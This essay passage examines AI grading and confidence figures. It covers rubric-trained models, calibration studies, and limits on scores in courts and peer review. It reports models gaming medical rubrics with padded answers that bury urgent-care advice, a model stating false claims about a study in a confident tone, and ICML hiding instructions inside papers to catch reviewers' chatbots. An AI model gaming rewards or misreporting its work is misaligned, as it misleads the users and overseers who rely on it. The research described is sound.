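Mahmoud and colleagues separate two ways this kind of training can go wrong. The first is that the judge credits criteria the answer doesn't meet. They trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had three much stronger models check its verdicts. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly counted as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts, the same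 ambiguity that divided the human annotators in *ICLE++*. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The second problem is that the rubric is incomplete. Even when the better judge was used in training, the three strong models' verdicts reversed depending on whether they used the rubric. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used it, but the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

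The rubrics' weights may explain the decline. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way in which it could mislead. This evidence is correlational, and the judges were all AI models, so it doesn't prove that the weights caused the decline.

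*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides more direct evidence that adding up the points can itself cause harm. The researchers trained a model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model's score on the detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, for whether the answer gets the important decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

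Suppose a rubric gives two points for telling the parents to seek urgent care and two for each of four general tips. An answer with all the tips but no urgent advice gets 8 out of 10. If the rubric instead groups the five criteria and gives points only when an answer meets all of them, the same answer gets 0. The researchers grouped their criteria this way, without rewording them, and recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. Their full method, which also cancels a group's points for specified failures, raised the trained model's score for important decisions to 36.8. That was still far below the untrained model's, although the trained model covered more of the detailed criteria.

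Training on a rubric does not always make answers worse. When two judges compared writing samples without using a rubric, they almost never preferred those from the untrained model. Developers are also looking for ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix faults in the rubric before training.

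### How people write for an AI marker

People may also change how they work when they know an AI will score the result, much as law schools changed in response to rankings. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. Everyone saw the same three criteria: interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption earned a one-dollar bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph.

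| | Expecting a human judge | Expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average score from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average score from human graders (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote more in less time and were twice as likely to paste in text, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of outside help. It is less clear whether their captions were worse, since ChatGPT gave them lower scores but the human graders gave them slightly higher ones. Among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders preferred those by people who had expected a human judge. But longer captions tended to get higher scores from both, perhaps because they contained more detail, so adjusting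 for length removes something that may have made the captions better.

The criteria and bonuses were the same for both groups, so the difference in behaviour came from which judge people expected. Those who expected a human also said they would be happier to get a high score, which may be why they took more time. Students may respond differently, since they care about more than a one-dollar bonus and can learn over a term what a particular model rewards.

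The researchers also had both ChatGPT and three graduate students score every caption. ChatGPT's scores cost $11.67 and took a day of programming. The students' scores cost $6,480, and each student spent an average of 54 hours on them. Because the difference in cost is so large, schools and employers may accept some change in how people write.

### Which parts can be objective

Adding up the weighted criterion scores is objective in Porter's sense, since anyone who does the sum will get the same total. Some judgments on individual criteria can come close. Two readers can check whether the bus essay gives evidence from a second city, and in Zhu's test with a checklist of specific points, Claude's totals closely followed the correct ones. But readers can't settle whether the evidence is "convincing" in the same way, and calculating the total precisely doesn't change that.

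Data can help choose the weights when the score is meant to predict something, such as a student's later grades. But if the school is deciding what it values in an essay, no data can show whether the quality of the argument should count for 50% of the score or 30%. The school can publish its choice and apply it to everyone, which protects students from favouritism but doesn't make the choice objective.

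Some rankings don't depend on the weights. If a third essay scored 8 for argument, 5 for evidence and 8 for style, the bus essay, with 9, 6 and 8, would beat it under any positive weights. A school could let the software rank such pairs if it trusted the criterion scores. The order of the bus and tram essays does depend on the weights, so a teacher would have to decide whether the better argument or the better style should count for more.

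## Do confidence figures mean what they say?

Data can show whether a confidence figure is right, though they can't settle how much style should count in an essay. The chatbot's 85% for the date in the bus essay could have come from asking the model how confident it was, from its token probabilities, or from agreement among repeated replies. These methods estimate different things and go wrong for different reasons.

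### Three ways to get 85%

A model's stated confidence in an answer is supposed to be the chance that the answer is right, but it also depends on whose answer it seems to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six freely downloadable models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were in the answer. They presented the answer either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. Confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own. A teacher might therefore get a more cautious figure by pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation and asking whether it is right.

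Token probabilities estimate how likely the model was to write those particular words at that point. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, software usually reports their geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The result can be low even when the model strongly favours one answer. For example, the model might put 50% on "14 March" and 45% on "March 14", which are the same date. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that these scores depend on the rule for combining token probabilities, and that wording and length can distort them.

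The text before the answer affects the score even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer the same and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four sets of questions, the score based on token probability averaged 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The first score was usually too low and the second was always too high. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the change reversed which measure looked better calibrated, stated confidence or token probability. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which to use.

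Agreement across samples measures how often the model gives the same answer, not how often that answer is right. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in eight out of ten attempts, so its wrong answer would get a confidence of 80%. The method also takes more computation, since the model has to answer many times, and it suits dates better than essay comments because software has to identify which replies match.

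### Measuring calibration

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

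Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions.

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 20 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 70–89% | 30 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 11 points. The chatbot was underconfident in the lowest band and overconfident in the other two, but these errors don't cancel out because the formula uses the absolute size of each gap.

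The ECE depends on how the answers are divided into bands. If the researchers put all 100 answers in a single band, the average confidence would be 82% and 75% of the answers would be right, so the ECE would fall to 7 points even though the answers were the same. Researchers commonly use ten equal bands, but calibration doesn't require that number.

### Calibrated but useless

A low ECE doesn't mean that the figures help anyone decide which answers to trust. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A, from the earlier example, gives a confidence of 70% every time. Model B gives 90% for each right answer and 80% for each wrong one.

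| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 70 right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence in the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 points | 31 points |
| Chance that a right answer gets a higher figure than a wrong one (ties count as half) | 50% | 100% |

The last row measures *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model A's figures are no better than chance for choosing which answers to check. Model B is badly calibrated, but anyone who has seen its record can reject every answer marked 80%. Someone with enough past answers can correct poor calibration by relabelling the figures, but relabelling can't make Model A's figures informative.

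A recent test on unsolved mathematics produced figures much like Model B's, though with weaker discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, and the model resolved nine of the remaining 87.

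| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error was 51 percentage points, but a problem the model resolved had a higher stated chance than one it didn't about 71% of the time. A mathematician could therefore use the figures to choose where to start, but not to predict how many problems the model would resolve. The model had picked the problems itself, and picking those with the highest estimates tends to favor problems whose chances are overestimated. Its figures for ordinary questions may therefore be much more accurate.

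Combining methods can improve discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three medium-sized models that write out long reasoning before answering. The table shows how often a right answer got a higher figure than a wrong one.

| Source of the figure | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
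|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one attempt | 71% | 74% | 69% |
| Stated confidence, averaged over eight attempts | 81% | 78% | 73% |
| Agreement among eight attempts | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement, two attempts | 84% | 80% | 75% |

Using both measures with two attempts worked better than using either one with eight, which suggests that the measures fail on different answers. Results still varied widely by subject matter. On law questions, the stated confidence from one attempt separated right from wrong answers only 57% of the time.

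### How current models do

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models usually stated far more confidence than their accuracy justified. In 2025 Ulmer and colleagues still found calibration errors of up to 44% in commercial models. Some newer models, but not all, do much better.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that could only be guessed, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Someone who guessed between the four options and always said 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.19. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.10, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.37. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration,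 so a good score doesn't mean that every figure was right. Claude's were somewhat too low on all four types of question.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models answered each of 41 questions about made-up financial documents three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 of its answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% for 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. However, only 65% of the 20 answers to which it gave between 80% and 89% were right. Using Sánchez's four confidence bands, the expected calibration error (ECE) comes to about 16 points for GPT-5.6-sol and 4.5 for Fable 5.

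GPT-5.6-sol's confidence figures have much the same fault as Model A's. They are nearly identical, so they give a user little help in choosing what to check. The test is small, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than measured.

Calibration can also change a lot between versions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 27 points for Gemini 3 and 12 for Gemini 3.1 on a test of filling gaps in proofs. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model on that test. A school that tested one version would have to test the next one too.

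Training a model to follow instructions, which happens after it has learned to predict text, is one cause of overconfidence. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' six models, this training raised accuracy by about 4 points and the calibration error of the token probabilities by 13. Other training can reduce the error. A method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cut the ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used in training. On other kinds of question, it cut the ECE from 30.5 to 18.2, which is still above the 17.6 measured on familiar questions before the training.

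### Commitment and correctness

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure may partly reflect something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or on a ten-level scale of labels. In the second, it received its own answer again and had to choose between giving it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". The first-phase prompts did not mention this choice.

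Kumaran then measured how well the stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and answers the model gave from those it withheld. Across eight models, stated confidence was on average 16 points better at predicting whether the model gave an answer than whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

That gap alone proves little. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its stated confidence would perfectly predict which answers it withheld, even if the rating was only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore took four models that answered without written reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that the token probabilities could predict. On the ten-level scale, the remainder still separated answers the models gave from those they withheld a median of 64% of the time, but it separated right answers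 from wrong ones only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Evidence from inside Google's Gemma 4 supported the same conclusion. A simple classifier was applied to the model's internal activity just after it had answered, before it received the second prompt. The classifier separated answers the model would later give from those it would withhold 94% of the time, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only 66% of the time. Kumaran also changed how often the model withheld answers by altering the activity in a direction linked specifically to stated confidence.

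The finding is about relative strength, since stated confidence still identified right answers better than chance and the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. The test on the remainder also depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness. This is doubtful for models that reason at length, because stated confidence identified right answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make with such models. The experiment that altered internal activity used only Gemma 4, and the study did not identify what in training causes the pattern.

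If the pattern holds for the models people use, a confidence figure of 85% is partly a sign that the model would give this answer instead of "I don't know". Relabelling the figures to match past accuracy would fix their calibration but wouldn't change which answers get the highest figures.

### What miscalibration does to users

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles, more than the 26% that people got right in a pilot. Each piece of advice expressed high, medium or low confidence in words rather than digits.

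The researchers called the confidence calibrated when it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice. On those puzzles, the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. On puzzles where confidence was low for right advice or high for wrong advice, the advice raised accuracy by only 2 points. People tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject right advice given with low confidence.

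This shows that people act on confidence, but the contrast is more extreme than that between a good model and an overconfident one. In the miscalibrated cases, the labels gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, whereas GPT-5.6-sol's figures are too high but don't consistently favour its wrong answers. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. The researchers avoided percentages because people interpret them differently. Some studies have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium, so percentages might have a weaker or stronger effect than the labels did.

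Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did use percentages, with a more realistic error in the stated confidence, in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI. The AI was 70% accurate for all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

| AI's average confidence | Correctly noticed that it was too low or too high | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
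|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 points |

When the confidence figures were off by ten points in either direction, people lost around 40% of the benefit, and most of them didn't notice the error. Their trust in the AI was about the same in all three groups. The error is hard to notice because nobody can tell from a few answers whether "80%" should have been "70%". Even if 80% is accurate, seven right answers out of ten is an ordinary result.

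In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice. Overall, they did no better than people without this help. People evidently find it easier to recognise that a confidence figure is too high than to work out how much to rely on the answer.

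### One figure for the answer, or one for every word

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and some are more likely to be correct than others. A display could show the uncertainty of the whole answer, of each step in the reasoning or of each word. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared these options in an experiment. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

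One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, and a fourth saw the least certain words shaded in red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 34% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | no clear change | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 67% | 25% | 65% |
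| Shaded words | 73% | no clear change | 65% |

Shading words made people agree with the AI more, although it was meant to draw attention to doubtful passages. Scoring each argument left agreement unchanged but led people to search less and click fewer links. One participant in that group saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. The single score made people slightly less sure of their own answers. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, so none of the displays clearly helped.

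The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The researchers took the word scores from token probabilities but asked the model for the other two kinds, and each display had its own graphics. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, an old model whose confidence was often too high, so more accurate confidence figures might have helped people more. But people can evidently treat a detailed display as a reason to stop checking, even when it adds no evidence that the answer is right.

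### What 85% could refer to

In the interviews before the experiment on percentages and labels, some people took a confidence figure to mean the chance that an answer was right, some took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, and one took it as a sign that the AI had already checked the answer. These interpretations warrant different behaviour.

Suppose the teacher asks a chatbot which cities have made their buses free, and it replies with five claims about five cities, marked "85% confident". If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, about 15 in 100 such answers contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, each claim must be right about 97% of the time, since 0.97⁵ is about 0.85.

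If 85% is instead the share of claims that are right, the same calculation gives 0.85⁵ = 0.44, so more than half of such answers would contain at least one mistake. A teacher who wanted to copy the whole list into a lesson should be much more worried in this case, but would see the same thing on the screen.

None of the three methods involves looking anything up. A model can state 85%, assign high probabilities to its words and repeat the same answer twenty times without consulting a source. Some chatbots do search the web first, but a percentage doesn't show whether they did or whether the source supports the claim. The teacher may see little reason to check the answer if they think the chatbot has already done so.

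Sánchez argues that people who have to sign off on an answer need a "receipt" instead, a reference to a specific document that someone else can open and compare with the claim. The paper reports that during its preparation, Fable 5 gave accurate tables of the results but also made three false statements about the study's design and files, all in the same confident tone. This is only one case, but a single confidence figure for those replies would not have shown which parts were false. Sánchez found the errors by questioning the inconsistencies and checking the original files.

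## The case for restricting scores

A model's score can influence people who have no way to check it, and warning them about this may not help. A school worried about the 7.8 a model gave the bus essay could restrict the score itself. It could have the model give no score, hide the score until the teacher has marked the essay, replace it with a band or a range, or forbid grades based on the score alone.

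| Restriction | What it would block | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| No number | Anchoring on the mark, and easy comparison of 7.8 with 7.4 | The influence of the model's comments |
| Number hidden until the teacher has judged | Any effect on how the teacher reads the essay and on the first mark | The temptation to revise that mark, and the fear of having to defend it |
| Band or range | The false precision of the decimal, and comparisons within a band | Anchoring on the band, and sharp jumps at its edges |
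| No decision on the score alone | Automatic passes and failures | Every effect on the person who sees the score and decides |

None of these rules stops a teacher from trusting the AI because it is a machine.

### Numbers in court

Courts faced this problem long before language models. In 1964 someone pushed a woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses said a white woman with a blonde ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache drove off in a yellow car. The police arrested a couple, Malcolm and Janet Collins, but the witnesses had trouble identifying them, so the prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to assume a probability for each of six features: 1/10 for a partly yellow car, 1/4 for a man with a moustache, 1/10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1/3 for blonde hair, 1/10 for a Black man with a beard and 1/1,000 for an interracial couple in a car.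 The product was one in 12 million, and the jury convicted both.

The California Supreme Court overturned Malcolm Collins's conviction. Writing for the court in *People v. Collins*, Sullivan (1968) explained that the prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures. Multiplying them was also wrong, because the features weren't independent (many men with beards also have moustaches). Even a correct figure would have shown only how rare such couples were, not the chance that this couple was innocent. If there were 24 million couples who could have done it, two would be expected to match the description, so the chance that a given matching couple was innocent would be about one in two.

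A better expert could have avoided these mistakes. But Sullivan also thought few jurors could resist giving too much weight to a numerical index of guilt, because the other things they had to consider, such as whether a witness was mistaken or lying, had no numbers.

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe developed this second objection. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, was answering a proposal by Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley to help jurors combine statistics with other evidence using Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability. In their example, a palm print like the defendant's is found on a murder weapon, and one person in a thousand has such a print. If the jurors thought before hearing this that the chance of guilt was 25%, it becomes

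0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) ≈ 0.997

Tribe pointed out that this leaves out some obvious possibilities. A murderer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and someone might have framed the defendant by planting the defendant's own knife. If there is a 10% chance that a guilty defendant would leave no matching print, and a 10% chance that an innocent one was framed, the result is

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) ≈ 0.75

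Nobody has evidence for either 10%, so an expert would probably leave both out and give the jury 99.7%. Tribe concluded that putting numbers on only some of the evidence could cause more mistakes than using no numbers at all, because jurors would neglect whatever had no number. Later experiments by Chang and colleagues on hotels and interns found a similar bias. With the bus essay, a teacher might give the 7.8 more weight than a suspicion that the student had invented a source.

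Tribe argued that if allowing a method makes its misuse likely, the misuse counts against allowing it, even if the fault lies with the people who misuse it. But he objected only to the formal use of such calculations at trial, and he thought that professionals with enough time and training might learn to handle them. A teacher who marks hundreds of essays is closer to such a professional than a juror is. But experience did not stop dice rolls from influencing the sentences that legal professionals chose.

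Tribe's critics prefer to improve the calculations. LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013) quotes an argument that forensic science now depends on data, so lawyers should make sure the mathematics is sound instead of excluding it. Niall (2025), in *Lessons in mathematics*, a speech by the chief justice of the Australian state of Victoria, compares AI with statistical evidence because the value of both depends on the data and methods behind them. Improving the calculations answers Sullivan's complaint about unfounded figures but not Tribe's objection, since his 99.7% came from correctly applying the formula to incomplete inputs.

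### Considering a score without relying on it

American courts have admitted scores with warnings attached. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, based partly on a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. The company kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the score.

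The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) upheld the sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons for it. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), sets out the conditions that the court imposed. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

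- the method is secret
- the score describes groups and can't identify which individuals are dangerous
- nobody has tested the program on offenders in Wisconsin
- studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are
- its makers designed it for decisions after sentencing, such as how to supervise an offender

Most of the warnings given to judges with these scores concern validity, and they are sensible. The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that they still won't work, because they don't specify how far to discount the score. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to ignore a high score or reduce it slightly. The comment also predicts that anchoring will affect judges without their noticing. Experiments support both points. Forewarning people did not reduce anchoring in the replication that Röseler and colleagues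 cite, and people who learned that an AI was overconfident did no better than those who didn't.

One of the Wisconsin judges stressed that the court had allowed judges to *consider* a score, not to *rely* on it. Although the legal distinction is clear, it is psychologically doubtful, since anchoring can affect people who only consider a number. Requiring judges to give other reasons may not help much either, because a judge who has moved towards the score can usually find something else in the file that supports the result.

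In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that only the lender had made a decision. If the court had agreed, nobody would have been answerable, because SCHUFA could say that the lender had decided, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

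The ruling doesn't ban such scores, because the law allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to, with safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene. But the ruling does make a nominal human decision a weak defence. If an employer rejected almost everyone whom a hiring tool scored below 3 out of 5, the rule would probably still apply to the score even if a manager clicked "reject". Whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score is in effect a question about the weight on advice, although the court set no threshold.

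In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people are entitled to learn about such a score (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that showing her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A school could do something similar with a language model by adding a second city to the bus essay and asking for a new mark. The change in the mark would be more informative than the model's account of its reasons, though it might take several runs to distinguish the change from random variation.

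### Conferences that leave out the number

The clearest current examples of withholding scores come from academic peer review. When AAAI (2025) announced its pilot of AI reviews, it listed "No Numerical Ratings from LLMs" among the ways it would preserve human judgment. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) describes the AI review as factual and leaves subjective judgments to people. The stated purpose was therefore to keep the final judgment with people, which is broader than preventing scores from anchoring reviewers. AAAI's instructions to reviewers call the absence of ratings an experiment.

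The results give another reason to leave out the verdict. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews above human ones for thoroughness and for finding technical errors. But their most common written complaint was that the AI often misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact, and they also said it dwelt on minor issues. An overall rating depends on these judgments about what matters, so it would have relied on what the AI did worst.

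Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed how they evaluated or interpreted the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. This suggests that AI reviews without scores had a modest influence, but people don't always notice when something has influenced them. No papers received an AI rating, so the survey can't show whether a number would have changed more minds. Some respondents still worried that the AI reviews could mislead decision-makers.

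AAAI's 2027 conference keeps the 2026 rule that reviewers see the AI review only after submitting their own. In 2026, however, senior committee members, who recommended which papers should go forward, could read the AI review as soon as it was ready. AAAI also kept reviewers who joined in the second phase from seeing the earlier human reviews until they had submitted their own, so the delay isn't specific to AI reviews.

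An AI can have a sizeable role in peer review even if it makes no recommendation. In 2027 ECIS, a conference on information systems, will offer AI reviews without recommendations and tell editors to give them less weight than human reviews. But according to the ECIS *FAQ*, the organisers will recruit only two people for each paper because the AI can serve as the third reviewer, which leaves one fewer person who might disagree with it.

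Other conferences restrict what reviewers may ask language models to do. ICML, a machine learning conference, assigned its 2026 reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the text of a review, but not to assess the paper's quality or list its strengths and weaknesses. The second policy is much broader than a ban on scores because it also excludes the model's written opinion of the paper.

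A ban on using language models in peer review is hard to enforce. ICML detected AI-written reviews by hiding instructions in the papers that were visible to language models but not to people. According to the LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty*, it caught 506 reviewers who had used language models despite the ban, 51 of them in more than half of their reviews. A reviewer who privately pastes a paper into a chatbot can also ask for a score out of ten, and the organisers will not know what it was. QIP, a quantum computing conference, allows more use of AI, but its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* requires reviewers to disclose that use, verify any AI analysis they rely on and answer personally for every score. Disclosure leaves a record, but it depends on reviewers being honest.

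A school could adopt the AAAI rule quite easily by having software comment on essays without marking them. The rule would be harder to adopt in hiring, because employers mostly buy screening software to reduce hundreds of applicants to a shortlist.

### Judging before seeing the score

Hiding the model's score until the teacher has marked the essay can make the average of their two marks more accurate. Suppose the teacher's marks and the model's marks each have a typical error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of √(1/2), or about 0.71. If the teacher sees the model's mark first and the errors become correlated at 0.5, the average has a typical error of √(3/4), or about 0.87. The correlation removes more than half of the gain from a second opinion, although the two marks still look like separate judgments.

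But judging first doesn't stop people from deferring later. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled and in the experiment with pathologists, people made their own estimates first and still moved towards the advice.

Other research suggests that delay reduces deference but doesn't eliminate it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) describes work on *cognitive forcing*, designing software so that people have to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and others, such designs reduced overreliance, but people had to work harder and liked the software less. One of the designs asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. If a school required this, teachers might therefore enter a careless first mark just to see the score.

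Experienced reviewers can also be selective about late advice. At the ICLR conference in 2025, an AI tool commented on reviews after reviewers had submitted them. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers revised about a quarter of the reviews. They welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper. The tool gave no scores and commented on the reviews, not the papers, so this is only indirect evidence about how a teacher would react to a score of 7.8 that arrived late.

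The first mark is also a useful record. If the teacher writes down 6.0 before seeing the model's 7.8, the school can calculate how far the teacher moved and check later whether moving helped. The school could also keep the model's score from the teacher and, if the two marks are far apart, send the essay to a second teacher who sees neither mark. Tribe suggested a similar arrangement for trials, in which a judge could use a statistic to decide whether the other side had to produce evidence, without the jury having to weigh the number.

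### Traffic lights and bands

Replacing a number with a band hides small differences, which helps if they are mostly noise. Markus and her co-authors tested this with 104 people who played customer service staff. For each of ten emails, participants chose from eight prepared answers that an AI had ranked. Half saw a decimal beside each answer, and the others saw a traffic light. On two of the emails, the AI ranked the right answer second.

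| Scores of the AI's top two answers | Lights shown for them | Chose correctly with lights | Chose correctly with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 84% | 96% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 88% | 66% |

The researchers suggest that the lights helped when two similar scores got the same colour, which left the choice to the participant. The lights did harm when two scores got different colours, because a red light seemed to rule out the right answer.

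Two emails are too few to settle which display is better, and one may have been harder. The decimals group also did better on an email that the AI had ranked correctly (96% compared with 80%), which the researchers can't explain. Their account is still plausible, because any set of bands has edges. If a school called marks from 6 up to 8 "good" and marks of 8 or above "excellent", essays with 6.1 and 7.9 would look the same, while essays with 7.9 and 8.1 would look different. Random variation in the model's marks could then hurt a student just below the edge more than it would if the school reported decimals.

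A range avoids fixed cutoffs, and a wide one would give teachers a reason to rely on their own reading. But readers often overlook how wide a range is, so a school would have to explain what width is normal. Teachers could also anchor on the midpoint. If the software showed "6 to 9" for the bus essay, the midpoint would be 7.5, which is hardly different from 7.8.

### Words, shortlists and audits

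The most obvious objection to withholding scores is that words sway people too, as the AI's unhedged answers did in the experiment with medical questions. Defenders of restriction can reply that a comment at least gives the teacher something to check. But that helps only if the teacher is willing to check it, and the answers in that experiment seem to have discouraged people from checking.

Readers may also turn the words back into numbers. A teacher who has to enter a mark must decide what the model's comment is worth, and a colleague may decide differently, just as Kent's fellow board members assigned different odds to "a serious possibility". Withholding the 7.8 then replaces a visible number with a private one that nobody can examine.

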